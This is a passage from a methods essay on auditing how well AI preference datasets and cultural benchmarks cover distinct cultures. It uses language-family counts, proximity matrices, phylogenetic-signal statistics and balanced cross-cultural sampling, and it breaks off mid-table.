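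The most serious omission in the tally above is minorities, which a count of countries misses however carefully an auditor assigns each country. Malaysia counts as Austronesian because Malay is its main language, although millions of Malaysians are of Chinese or Indian descent. India counts as Indo-European, although more than 200 million Indians speak Dravidian languages. New Zealand counts as English-speaking, which leaves out the Māori.

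A sample that represents a country in some respects may still miss small groups within it. Agarwal and colleagues matched each country's 100 respondents to its population by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, but not by religion, ethnicity, region or home language. If a group makes up 1% of a population, a random sample of 100 will contain none of its members about 37% of the time. If it makes up 5%, the sample will probably include a few, but too few to show what the group thinks. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish data that record a person's group from data with enough people from that group to estimate its views.

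Labelling data by language hides some cultural differences and some similarities. A Spanish label groups Spain with Mexico, and an English label groups Britain with its former colonies, so a model can score well on a language while being accurate about only one of the societies that use it. Language labels also separate people who may share much of their culture, such as Malays and Chinese Malaysians who attend the same schools and live under the same laws.

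A country's zone is an unreliable guide to its people's religion, even though several zones have religious names. PLURAL's table places Bosnia and Herzegovina in Orthodox Europe, although about half of its people are Muslim and others are Catholic. Czechia is in Catholic Europe, although most Czechs belong to no church. The names describe a historical tradition that shaped a group of countries. A developer who took them as the religions of the people surveyed would conclude that PLURAL has no European Muslims.

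AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, object to national units on more general grounds. Drawing on anthropology, they argue that states are political constructions shaped by colonial history and movement across borders, and that cultures overlap, change and contain disputes. They examined about twenty benchmarks and named six that treat nations as cultures: BLEnD, CDEval, CulturalAtlas, LLM-GLOBE, SeaExam and X-FACTR. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as representing "Middle Eastern culture". They picked the benchmarks by hand, so the proportion is not an estimate of how common the practice is.

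If cultures have no clear edges, any tally of them is artificial, including one by language family. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend keeping the nation as one layer among several, alongside local communities and communities that cross borders. An auditor would therefore repeat the tally for every grouping that the data record, such as religion, ethnicity and home language, and report where the results differ. The auditor would also list groups that the data cannot identify, such as a minority whose members a survey recorded only as Malaysians.

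### Auditing other datasets

Community Alignment, the preference dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built after their survey, has 233,319 comparisons between model replies from raters in the same five countries. The raters' languages are English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, which are all Indo-European, so the effective number of families is 1. The effective number of branches is 2.3, because three of the five languages are Romance. The effective number of zones is 3.6, because France and Italy are both in Catholic Europe and each of the other three countries is in a separate zone.

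The dataset's raters were balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and few sources are better for learning what people in those five countries prefer. But it is weak evidence about cultures in general. Other researchers can also misdescribe its composition. Agarwal and colleagues say it includes three non-Western countries, but of the five only Brazil and India could qualify.

An audit of preference data should also include the replies that raters could choose from. Raters cannot express a preference for a traditional answer if none is offered, however many countries they come from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model wrote four replies independently, at least one favoured traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one favoured survival values 30% of the time. When they asked the model for four replies with diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used the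 second approach to build Community Alignment.

PRISM's raters come from far more countries but are spread very unevenly across them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports participants born in 75 countries and living in 38. The British and American shares are large because the researchers wanted representative samples of those two countries as well as breadth elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues put the two countries' combined share at over 40%. Even if Britain and the United States had 20% each and the other 73 countries shared the rest equally, the effective number of countries would be only about 12.

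The actual figure is probably lower, because the remaining raters are not spread evenly. In most regions outside Europe, one or two birth countries supply most of the participants. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study with 530 of the original 1,500 participants, 21.5% were born in Britain, 20.6% in the United States and 8.9% in South Africa. The participants came from 52 birth countries, but the effective number of countries is about 9. This figure is only a rough guide to PRISM itself, because those who returned may differ from those who did not.

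The large national samples are useful for studying Britain or the United States, and a developer who wants a broader average can give them less weight. Weighting cannot make up for sparse coverage elsewhere. If a region has thirty participants and twenty-five of them come from one country, increasing the region's weight mostly increases that country's influence.

GlobalOpinionQA needs a separate audit for each question. Its questions come from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which cover different countries, and Pew changes its list from year to year. The dataset's full list of countries therefore overstates how many answered any one question. An auditor should count country-question pairs, because a country that took part in many surveys has more influence on a model's overall score than the list suggests, and two models tested on different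 subsets of questions may be scored against different sets of countries.

Few benchmarks report language families, but *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the family of each of the ten languages in CARB, a test of reward models. Its labels agree with those in the PLURAL table above for all eight countries whose main languages appear in both. Four of CARB's languages (English, Spanish, German and Russian) are Indo-European and the other six each come from a different family, so the effective number of families is about 4.5.

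Even this figure depends on what an auditor counts. The ten languages represent fourteen national cultures, because English covers two, Spanish two and Arabic three. Counting cultures instead of languages lowers the effective number to 3.9, and counting the 8,576 test items gives 4.3. CARB reports results by language, so a single Arabic score covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

CARB scores better but also has gaps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that they considered cultures from all five continents, but none of the fourteen cultures is from Africa or South America. Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese account for five of the seven language families. Japan, Korea and Vietnam all borrowed heavily from China, and a count of language families doesn't measure that influence.

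The table compares these datasets with *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark whose designers chose ten country-language pairs "for global coverage". All the effective numbers are new calculations from the published lists.

| Dataset | Units counted | Indo-European | Effective number of families | Large regions with no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLURAL | 20 countries | 14 | 2.0 | Middle East and North Africa |
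| Community Alignment | 5 countries | 5 | 1.0 | Africa, Middle East, East and South-East Asia |
| CARB | 10 languages | 4 | 4.5 | Africa, South Asia, South America |
| XL-SafetyBench | 10 countries | 5 | 3.3 | Africa, Latin America |

The two ten-language benchmarks have a higher effective number of language families than the twenty-country dataset. But PLURAL is the only one of the four with a country in Africa, and its effective number of families would be almost the same without Zimbabwe. The formula measures how evenly a dataset covers the groups it has, so a small group adds little to the result. The last step of an audit, listing what is missing, therefore matters as much as the calculation.

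### How benchmarks define cultural groups

*Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 text-only datasets for evaluating how well language models handle culture. Two researchers independently recorded how each dataset defined its groups, allowing more than one answer, and a third settled any disagreement that remained after discussion. Region was the most common basis, used in 80 datasets, followed by language in 61. Only 13 used gender, 12 socioeconomic status, 9 age, 8 religion and 7 ethnicity.

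The reviewers assigned the region label to 80 of the 105 datasets (76%) and the language label to 61 (58%). The paper's summary reports 37.9% and 28.9%, which makes region and language look less dominant than they are. Those percentages are shares of the 211 labels assigned, although a footnote describes them as shares of the datasets.

Wu and colleagues also asked whether each dataset represented differences within a group. They classed 102 of the 105 as majority-focused, usually because the test compared a model's answers with a single dominant or typical one. The three exceptions (GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and KorNAT) all concern values, where surveys record how answers are distributed. They found no dataset that represented such differences for subjects such as food, family and language.

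Only six of the datasets covered Singapore, and none of the six defined groups by gender, socioeconomic status or ethnicity. A developer could therefore pass all six with a model that answered well about the habits of Singapore's Chinese majority but poorly about those of its Malay and Indian citizens. An audit by country would count Singapore as covered, and an audit by main language could not show which Singaporeans had been asked.

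## Measuring how related cultures are and how far values follow

An audit by language family treats cultures as either related or unrelated, so Sweden counts as no closer to Iceland than to India. A proximity matrix measures degrees of closeness in a table with a row and a column for each culture. Each cell contains a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely related the two cultures are or how near they are geographically.

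The matrix describes the countries' histories and positions, not their values. Sweden and Iceland could be closely related and still differ on religion. A builder also needs to measure phylogenetic signal, which is how much related cultures resemble each other on a given trait. When the signal is weak, even closely related cultures are nearly independent cases for that trait.

### Building a proximity matrix

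Claessens and colleagues built two matrices for 269 nations, one from languages and one from distances. For the first, they took the family trees in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, and joined them at a single root to make one global tree. The proximity of two languages depends on how far back their most recent common ancestor lies:

s = (nᵣ − nᵢ) ÷ nᵣ

Here nᵣ is the number of steps on the longest path from the root to a present-day language, and nᵢ is the number on the longest path from the two languages' common ancestor to a present-day language. A language's proximity to itself is 1, because nᵢ is zero. Two languages from different families share only the root as an ancestor, so nᵢ equals nᵣ and their proximity is 0.

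Most countries have several languages, so the next step is to average over speakers:

w = Σ Σ pⱼ qₖ sⱼₖ

The formula takes each pair of languages, one from each country, multiplies the shares of people who speak them (pⱼ and qₖ) by the proximity of the two languages, and adds up the results. Claessens and colleagues included every language with at least one speaker per thousand people. If each person is counted under only one language, w is the average proximity between the languages of two people drawn at random, one from each country.

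Suppose there are two countries, Norria and Sudria, both invented for this example. In Norria, 80% of people speak Norrish and 20% speak Tavi. In Sudria, 90% speak Sudrish and 10% speak Tavi. If the global language tree is ten steps deep, and the longest branch below the common ancestor of Norrish and Sudrish is four steps, the proximity of those two languages is (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Tavi belongs to another family.

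| Language in Norria | Language in Sudria | Shares multiplied | Proximity of the languages | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norrish | Sudrish | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.432 |
| Norrish | Tavi | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Tavi | Sudrish | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tavi | Tavi | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **0.452** |

The same formula gives Norria a proximity of only 0.68 to itself, because two random Norrians often speak different languages. That number is a meaningful measure of diversity, but in a model each country must match itself perfectly. In an online tutorial on the method, Claessens solves this by setting every nation's distance from itself to zero before converting distances to proximities. He also divides by the largest distance in the sample, so the least related pair always scores 0. Adding one remote country can therefore change every other number in the table, so a builder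 who wants to compare datasets should divide by the same fixed maximum each time.

Claessens also notes that the matrix must be positive definite, meaning that no weighted combination of the countries' scores may have a variance of zero or less. A matrix can break this rule even when the proximity for each pair looks reasonable. Suppose country B has a proximity of 0.9 to both A and C, while A and C have a proximity of 0 to each other. If these were correlations between scores with a variance of 1, then A's score minus B's plus C's would have a variance of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, which is impossible. Anyone who adjusts cells by hand, for instance to reflect a known migration, needs to check the whole matrix again.

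For the simpler geographic matrix, Claessens and colleagues took the logarithm of the distance between each pair of capital cities, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted them from 1. The logarithm makes going from 500 to 1,000 kilometres count as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, which is sensible if contact falls off quickly with distance at first. Capitals are a crude choice for large countries. Russia's distance from Japan is measured from Moscow to Tokyo, about 7,500 kilometres, although the Russian island of Sakhalin is less than 50 kilometres from Hokkaido.

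A less obvious weakness of the language matrix is that its tree has no dates, so the formula counts steps in a classification rather than years. Linguists have divided some families into many nested groups and others into few. On a tree fifteen steps deep, two languages whose most recent common ancestor is the ancestor of their whole family have a proximity of 0.2 if the family has twelve levels and 0.8 if it has three, even if both families are equally old. Languages in thinly studied families can therefore look more closely related than they are, which would lead a builder to treat them as near duplicates.

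A measure based on word forms avoids this problem. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) compared 81 languages by scoring how much their basic words differ in sound. Pairs from different families get a graded value instead of an automatic zero. They acknowledge the drawback that similar words can reflect borrowing as well as inheritance. This matters for reconstructing history, but much less for measuring how far two cultures overlap.

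### Three measures of phylogenetic signal

Biologists devised the usual statistics for phylogenetic signal, and Macklin-Cordes and Round explain three of them for linguists. All three use a simple model of change called Brownian motion as a reference. In this model, a trait is equally likely to drift up or down at every moment, so the expected squared difference between two cultures grows in proportion to the time since they separated.

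Pagel's lambda (λ) is a multiplier applied to the resemblance that the tree predicts. If two cultures shared 60% of their history before they split, Brownian motion would give their scores a correlation of 0.6. A λ of 0.5 lowers that correlation to 0.3, and a λ of 0 makes it zero for every pair. The estimate of λ is the value that makes the observed scores most probable. An estimate near 1 means that the scores follow the tree about as closely as expected under Brownian motion, and one near 0 means that related cultures are no more alike than unrelated ones. Estimates become unreliable with fewer than 20 cultures.

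Blomberg's K is based on the ratio of two errors. The first is how far the scores typically lie from their average, and the second is the same quantity after allowing for the resemblance that the tree predicts. If related cultures have similar scores, the second error is small and the ratio is large. K is this ratio divided by the ratio expected under Brownian motion, a model of random drift along the tree, so an observed ratio of 1.5 against an expected 3 gives a K of 0.5. A K of 1 matches the model, a lower K means relatives resemble each other less than the model predicts, and a higher K means they resemble each other more.

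Researchers usually report K with a shuffling test. They randomly reassign the scores to cultures many times and check whether the real differences between relatives are smaller than in 95% of the shuffles. Macklin-Cordes and Round give no minimum number of cultures for K, but the test cannot reach that threshold with very few. Six cultures in three equally related pairs can be paired in only 15 ways, so even a perfect match between relatives would occur by chance one time in 15, more often than the usual limit of one in 20. With eight cultures in four pairs, there are 105 possible pairings, so a significant result is possible, but the test would detect only a very strong signal in so small a sample.

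The D statistic is for yes/no traits, such as whether a country allows divorce. It adds up the differences between neighbouring branches of the tree and compares the total with two benchmarks, one from shuffling the answers at random and one from simulating drift along the tree:

D = (observed − drift) ÷ (random − drift)

If the observed total is 12, the shuffles average 20 and the drift simulations average 10, then D is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The scale runs the opposite way from the other two, since 1 means a random scatter and 0 means as much clustering as drift would produce. D can fall below 0 when a trait is more clustered than drift would produce. D needs more than 50 cultures.

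| Statistic | Kind of trait | No signal | As strong as drift predicts | Cultures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | Continuous | 0 | 1 | At least 20 |
| K | Continuous | Near 0 | 1 | No fixed minimum; very weak with few |
| D | Yes/no | 1 | 0 | More than 50 |

The share of a country's people who agree with a statement is a continuous trait, so lambda or K suits most survey questions. Recording only whether a majority agrees would turn it into a yes/no trait, which loses information and more than doubles the number of countries needed.

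These minimums are hard for AI datasets to meet. PLURAL has twenty countries, just enough for lambda, and Community Alignment has only five. A dataset builder can instead estimate the signal from a larger survey that asked the same or a similar question, then apply that estimate to the countries in the dataset.

### How far national values follow ancestry and location

Claessens and colleagues made such estimates for four measures of national values. Two were the axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which they calculated from IVS data on 116 nations. The others were tightness (how strictly a society enforces its norms) and individualism (how far people put themselves before their groups). They estimated the share of the variation between nations that each matrix accounts for, a statistic similar to lambda. They put the language and distance matrices into one model, so the estimate for each controls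 for the other.

They judged the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a signal of zero versus a signal above zero. The percentages in the table are the approximate levels they compared their estimates with.

| Measure of values | Language ancestry | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional versus secular | About 50%; strong evidence of a signal | Strong evidence of a signal |
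| Survival versus self-expression | About 80%; strong evidence of a signal | About 20%; evidence unclear |
| Tightness | Strong evidence of a signal | Strong evidence of no signal |
| Individualism | Strong evidence of a signal | Evidence unclear |

Language ancestry matters for all four measures, while location clearly matters for only one. The data on survival values are compatible with either a modest effect of location or none, so they don't show that location has no effect. The result for tightness is firmer, but it is based on 57 nations, and a Bayes factor depends partly on how large a signal the analyst expected if one existed.

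An estimate of 80% refers only to differences between national averages, so it does not mean that a person's language largely determines their values. It also does not show that language itself causes the differences. Countries with related languages often share a religion, a legal tradition or a period under communist rule, and the language matrix captures the influence of anything that varies with language relatedness. Claessens and colleagues count colonial settlement as shared ancestry, so the resemblance between Britain and Australia is part of the estimate.

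Even ancestry and location are harder to separate than the table suggests. *Neighbours and relatives* (Bromham and Yaxley, 2023) points out that neighbours are often relatives too, as in Scandinavia, where countries have similar climates and a common heritage. Bentz et al. (2018) also found phylogenetic signal in the environments where languages are spoken, which means that related languages tend to occur in similar environments. If two matrices contain almost the same numbers, a model can estimate their combined effect fairly well, but there is little basis for dividing that effect between them.

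This is a serious problem for anyone studying why values differ, but a smaller one for dataset builders, who mainly need to know the combined effect.

The signal also varies greatly from one question to another. When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies, they estimated a language signal of 0.89 for the share of women in the labour force (95% interval 0.63 to 0.98), but only 0.07 for confidence in institutions (0 to 0.53). Multiplying the signal by two countries' proximity gives the correlation to expect between them because of ancestry. For Norria and Sudria, whose proximity is 0.45, it would be about 0.40 on women's employment and 0.03 on confidence in institutions. Because the overlap differs so much between questions, a single figure for how many independent cultures a dataset contains can't be right for every question in it. The estimate for institutions is also very uncertain,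 since the upper end of its interval would imply a correlation of 0.24.

### Borrowing, conquest and colonial languages

A family tree represents only descent, but values also spread through trade, conquest, religious conversion and migration. If these routes matter more than descent, a tree will group the wrong countries together. Evans, Greenhill and colleagues (2021), in *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution*, give an example from sport. Canadian football descends from rugby union, but when researchers built a family tree of football codes from their features, Canadian football came out closer to the American varieties, because generations of contact across the border had obscured its origin.

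Colonial languages raise the same problem when countries are classified by official language. Nigeria, whose official language is English, would fall in the Germanic branch with Britain, while neighbouring Benin, whose official language is French, would fall in the Romance branch with France. Yet Yoruba speakers live on both sides of the border. None of Nigeria's three largest languages is related to English. Hausa is Afro-Asiatic, and Yoruba and Igbo are Niger-Congo.

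Averaging over speakers helps, but the result then depends on who counts as a speaker. Nearly everyone in Britain speaks English, so Nigeria's proximity to Britain is roughly the share of Nigerians whom the data record as English speakers. That share is small if the data include only first languages. If they also include second languages and half of Nigerians qualify, the proximity rises to about 0.5, which is higher than the figure for Norria and Sudria, whose main languages are related. Neither figure is right for every trait. British rule shaped Nigeria's courts and schools, and answers to questions about law or education may reflect that. A shared official language is probably a weaker guide to what Nigerians think they owe their parents.

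Spanish in Latin America is a harder case, because settlers, the Catholic Church and Spanish law arrived along with the language. A language tree that places Mexico close to Spain therefore reflects real cultural ties. But most Mexicans also have Indigenous ancestors, many of whom gave up their own languages for Spanish. The tree leaves out whatever customs they kept, and it makes Mexico look nearly unrelated to Indigenous communities elsewhere in the region whose languages survived.

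Studies of smaller societies confirm that both descent and contact matter. *Diffusion and Inheritance of Language and Culture* reviews analyses of cultural similarity in New Guinea, all of which found that nearby communities were more alike even with language held constant. Most also found that communities with related languages were more alike with distance held constant, though this depended on how they defined similarity. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* found that the merging of cultures had reduced religious differences between societies, and it warns that ignoring such mixing can bias analyses that rely on a tree.

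Researchers can use simulations to test how much borrowing makes a tree-based analysis unreliable, because they set the true rate of borrowing themselves. Evans and colleagues review three such studies, which tested different things.

Greenhill, who also co-wrote the review, and colleagues tested whether researchers can still recover the correct tree when cultures borrow traits from each other. They generated data along two known trees with varying amounts of borrowing, then tried to reconstruct the trees from the data. The reconstructions remained very close to the true trees even when cultures borrowed about 15% of their traits every thousand years. They were less accurate when a few branches did most of the borrowing, or when the tree was lopsided with short branches.

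Nunn and colleagues asked whether analyses of other traits on a tree give correct results, and were much more pessimistic. They concluded that researchers should use phylogenetic comparative methods only when they are almost certain that traits pass from parent to daughter societies. Currie and colleagues replied that the simulated rates of borrowing were unrealistically high, and that in any case the phylogenetic methods did no worse than ordinary linear regression.

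The reply is reasonable, because borrowing is still a problem for an analyst who rejects the tree and runs an ordinary regression instead. But doing no worse than a method that ignores relatedness is a weak standard, and the reply doesn't establish what rate would be realistic for values. A rate of 15% per thousand years may be high for basic words such as "hand" or "bird", but attitudes to divorce or homosexuality have changed within a few decades in many countries, often in several neighbouring countries at once. Roberts and Winters (2013), in *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, note that researchers still disagree about how much cultural traits spread by contact and whether models of genetic change suit them.

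Evans and colleagues distinguish methods that work only if a trait followed the tree from methods that test whether it did. Reconstructing an ancestral society's beliefs is the first kind, and heavy borrowing can ruin it. A dataset builder needs only the second kind, which includes estimating phylogenetic signal. If a value has spread mainly by contact along routes unrelated to language, the estimated signal will be low and the tree will have little influence in the model. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that fix the role of ancestry in advance, such as giving each language family equal weight on every question, than against a model that estimates it.

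### Working with more than one matrix and more than one tree

Estimating the signal does not help if the matrix leaves out the connection that matters. Nigeria's values, for example, might resemble those of other former British colonies in ways that neither first languages nor distance would predict. Researchers can instead use several matrices and estimate from the data how much each contributes. If language ancestry accounts for 50% of the variation in some value and location for 30%, and Norria and Sudria have a linguistic similarity of 0.45 and a geographic proximity of 0.7, the expected correlation between them is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.44. A third matrix could represent colonial history, with a 1 for each pair of countries that belonged to the same empire and a 0 for every other pair.

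Claessens and colleagues list other possibilities, including distances between religious traditions, genetic distances, present-day links such as flights and social media, and cultural distances calculated from survey answers. Using these cultural distances to study the same survey answers would be circular, just as sampling by cultural zone is.

Adding every available matrix also causes problems. With twenty or thirty countries, a model can't separate the effects of five overlapping matrices. The controls may also remove what is being studied, and *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns that controls added by default can introduce bias as well as remove it. In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, a reply to criticism of their own methods, Claessens and colleagues at least agree with the principle in the title. For a dataset about family obligations,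 that might mean controlling for language, location and religion. Colonial history would be a better candidate for a dataset about attitudes to courts and police than for one about family life.

Evans and colleagues note that different parts of a culture can have different histories. A society might inherit its kinship rules from its ancestors, take its religion from missionaries and copy its constitution from a neighbour. Different matrices would then suit questions about kinship and questions about politics. Builders can test this by estimating the signal separately for each group of questions, if the survey covers enough countries.

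Linguists disagree about how the branches of many language families are arranged, and modern tree-building methods produce many plausible trees instead of a single best guess. Analysts can repeat a calculation on each tree and see whether the result changes. Macklin-Cordes and Round did this for a feature of pronunciation in 216 Pama-Nyungan languages of Australia, using 100 trees. D averaged −0.44 with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so disputes about the branches made no practical difference to the result.

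They also measured how often certain sounds occurred in 76 of these languages. K ranged from 0.34 to 1.32 across nine measures, and the shuffling test was significant in every case but two, both on the same tree. A researcher who used only that tree could have drawn the wrong conclusion about those two measures. Very similar traits in the same languages also differed widely in signal, which is another reason not to apply an estimate from one survey question to another without checking.

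The Australian case is favourable because it involves a single language family and features of language itself. A global tree also has to connect the families to each other, and linguists have little evidence for how to do that. Joining every family at one root, as Claessens and colleagues did, assumes that Japanese is exactly as far from Korean as it is from Zulu. Since some families probably have older connections, a builder can at least recompute the matrix with a few proposed links added and report whether the results change.

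Macklin-Cordes and Round argue that an analysis has to assume some tree, even if the only one available is doubtful. Treating all cultures as equally unrelated amounts to using what they call a star tree, in which every branch starts separately from the root. Its proximity matrix has a 1 for each culture with itself and a 0 everywhere else. The choice is therefore between an uncertain tree and one that is certainly wrong, and they cite evaluations in which incomplete or partly mistaken trees typically gave better results than a star tree.

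Not every tree improves the analysis. A tree that put Nigeria beside Britain, used without estimating lambda, could easily do more harm than treating the two as unrelated. Estimating lambda removes most of this risk, because a lambda of 0 turns any tree into a star, which treats all cultures as unrelated. The analyst doesn't have to choose between the tree and the star beforehand, since lambda can be estimated at 0 if the star fits the data best.

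### Country similarity inside language models

Researchers have begun to ask whether language models also represent some countries as similar, and whether these similarities match people's values. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) on everyday situations set in 75 countries, such as a host deciding what to do with a wrapped present. They recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it began to answer. They averaged the states for each country's situations to get a profile of how the model represents that country, then measured the distance between each pair of profiles.

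A second set of profiles, built for comparison from the World Values Survey, uses average answers to 33 questions and the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. The survey covered 43 of the 75 countries, which gives 903 pairs. Countries that were close in the survey also tended to be close in the models.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between model and survey distances | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
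| After removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Arif and colleagues controlled for the distance between countries and for whether they were in the same region and subregion. Each country appears in 42 of the 903 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would have overstated the evidence. They instead shuffled the country labels 2,000 times, and the shuffled data almost never produced correlations as high as the real ones. Geographic distance alone had a correlation of only 0.25 with the survey, so all three models tracked people's values at least as well as distance did.

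The result suggests that a model's performance on one country may help predict its performance on similar ones, which a benchmark's designer needs to know when deciding whether to add another country. But it does not establish this, because similar internal states need not lead to similar errors. A direct test would estimate the phylogenetic signal in a model's scores across countries.

Arif and colleagues also did not correct for language ancestry. Portugal and Brazil are far apart and in different regions, so similarities from their shared language and history remain in the corrected figures. The remaining similarity may therefore largely reflect shared descent, rather than a finer understanding of what people in each country value. The situations could also contribute, because they had a model write them from published profiles of each country's customs. Two countries with similar profiles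 would have similar situations, and a model might represent the countries alike for that reason alone.

The study was also limited by its English-only prompts, its fairly small models, and its treatment of each country as a single culture. A model could also place Sweden next to Norway and still be wrong about the values of both, so agreement about which countries resemble each other is weak evidence of accuracy on any one of them.

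Using a model's own distances as the proximity matrix would be a mistake when testing models, even though they are easy to compute and could cover any country. If a model wrongly treats Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan as interchangeable, its matrix would mark them as near duplicates, and a benchmark builder who relied on it would drop one of them or give both less weight. The benchmark would then be least sensitive where the model confuses two cultures.

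## Drawing a balanced sample of cultures

A builder who knows which cultures are closely related can avoid much of the overlap by choosing cultures that are only distantly related. Anthropologists and linguists have worked out several ways to do this. These methods mainly suit datasets meant to describe human cultures in general.

### One society from each area

Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, set out to give anthropologists a single sample that everyone could use, so that findings from different studies could be compared. They worked in four steps:

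1. They reviewed more than 1,250 societies to find those with the fullest descriptions.
2. They grouped neighbouring societies into clusters so similar, through diffusion or recent common origin, that no world sample should include two from the same cluster.
3. They combined the clusters into 200 sampling provinces, within which languages and customs still suggested historical connections.
4. They picked one society from each province, usually the best described.

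Murdock and White dropped two provinces because they could not tie the societies there to a place and date, and fourteen more because each resembled another province too closely. They split two other provinces in half, which brought the total to 186 societies, with 28 to 34 in each of six world regions.

Murdock and White tied each society to one community and one date, so that everything recorded about it would describe the same people at the same time. The dates run from about 1750 BC, for the Babylonians, to 1965. The builder of an AI dataset can't use their list of societies but can follow the same procedure, including the dating, because a country's survey answers from 2017 and its raters' judgments from 2026 may describe rather different populations.

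They also left out the English, French, Spanish and five other colonising peoples of Europe, on the grounds that the societies those peoples had ruled already reflected their cultures. Most AI datasets instead emphasise the colonisers' cultures.

The Human Relations Area Files (HRAF), a consortium that indexes descriptions of the world's cultures, built a probability sample by dividing the world into 60 culture areas and choosing one society at random from each. Only 206 societies were eligible, according to Carol Ember, Melvin Ember and Peter Peregrine's chapter in Bernard and Gravlee's *Handbook of Methods in Cultural Anthropology* (2015). Each needed at least 1,200 pages of cultural data and substantial work by at least two authors. The random selection was therefore among three or four heavily studied societies per area, on average. This prevented researchers from picking convenient cases,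 but it excluded societies that few people had written about.

Choosing the best-described society may do less harm than expected. Ember and her co-authors cite a study that compared the Standard Sample with a thousand random samples and found little bias except towards well-described societies.

### How much relatedness remained

Murdock and White tested their own sample for relatedness. They arranged the 186 societies in a chain, placing each one, as far as possible, between its closest and most similar neighbours. They then scored pairs of societies from 0 (alike) to 2 (very different) on each of four features: language, economy, political organisation and rule of descent. The total score would average 5.80 for random pairs, compared with 4.18 for adjacent societies in the Standard Sample and 3.28 for those in HRAF's larger collection. Taking one society per province had therefore removed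 only about a third of the larger collection's excess resemblance between neighbours, relative to random pairs.

Societies further apart in the chain were less alike, but the resemblance fell to about the level of chance only when they were nine places apart. Keeping every ninth society would leave about 20, which Murdock and White considered too few for reliable correlations. Fewer than 20 may actually be independent, because they checked only 10% to 20% of the sample for the longer intervals, and a test that small could easily miss a weak resemblance.

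Eff (2001), in *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?*, tested 1,700 variables recorded for these societies. He used Moran's I, a statistic that is positive when closely linked societies tend to have similar scores. His threshold would flag about 10% of variables by chance alone.

| Topic | Variables | Neighbours alike | Related languages alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence economy | 22 | 91% | 95% |
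| Adolescent initiation ceremonies | 32 | 100% | 97% |
| Traits taught in childhood | 44 | 45% | 55% |
| Divorce | 43 | 12% | 40% |
| Parental acceptance and control | 42 | 12% | 10% |
| **All variables** | **1,700** | **44%** | **43%** |

Bromham and colleagues, citing analyses of this kind, put the affected share at around half. The traits that parents teach children are probably the closest in the table to the values in AI datasets, and about half of those variables showed a link. The low figures elsewhere are weaker evidence of independence than they look, because the test could miss a real link in a variable recorded for only a few societies. *Dow Eff functions*, a software page based on work by Eff and Malcolm Dow, supplies the sample's data with code that accounts for such links.

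Careful sampling therefore reduces relatedness but doesn't remove it. *The Use of Cross-Cultural Research Methodology in the Study of Deep History* concludes that human societies share too much history for better sampling to eliminate the problem. Macklin-Cordes and Round add that balanced sampling discards most of the available data and still doesn't produce independent cases. Murdock and White, for example, kept only about 15% of the societies they reviewed.

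The complaint about waste is convincing when the data already exist. Someone with survey answers from 92 countries has little reason to discard 72 of those countries, and would usually do better to keep them all and account for their relatedness in the analysis. The complaint is much weaker for a builder who can afford to recruit raters in only twenty countries, because they must leave most countries out anyway.

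### Areas and large families

The linguist Matthew Dryer proposed a design that allows some relatedness among the languages sampled within an area. As Macklin-Cordes and Round describe it, a researcher divides the world into five large areas, samples language groups within each at about the level of Romance or Germanic, and runs the same test separately in every area. A pattern counts as significant only if it appears in all five areas, and Dryer called agreement in four a "trend". If each area were equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean in the predicted direction one time in 32. This assumes the areas are independent, which is doubtful.

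A pattern found in one area may not hold elsewhere, as an example from Ember and her co-authors shows. Some anthropologists expected couples to settle near the husband's family where men did most of the work of getting food, and near the wife's where women did. Data from North America supported this, but worldwide samples did not, and in Oceania the relationship tended to be reversed. The builder of a twenty-country benchmark could choose four countries from each of five areas and check whether a model's weakness appears in every area.

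A second problem is that language families differ in size. Basque is a family by itself, while Niger-Congo has more than a thousand languages, so a sample with one language from each represents very little of the variety within Niger-Congo. Jan Rijkhoff and Dik Bakker's method can take several languages from one family, with more from families whose trees branch more densely.

A simplified version of the formula gives each family one place and divides the rest in proportion to the number of branchings in its tree. Suppose there are twenty places for four families with 50, 25, 5 and no branchings. Each family gets one place, and the other sixteen are split 10, 5, 1 and 0, for a total of 11, 6, 2 and 1. A family that linguists have studied closely will have more known branchings, so it may get more places than it should.

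### Selecting by tree length

If a family tree has branch lengths, a builder can choose cultures directly from it by repeatedly adding the culture that contributes the most branch length not covered by those already chosen. Conservation biologists use the same measure to decide which species to protect.

In an invented example, the family tree of six societies has its root 10 time units ago. A and B split 1 unit ago, and C split from their line 4 units ago. D and E split 3 units ago. F split from the others at the root.

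| Step | Society added | New branch | Total covered |
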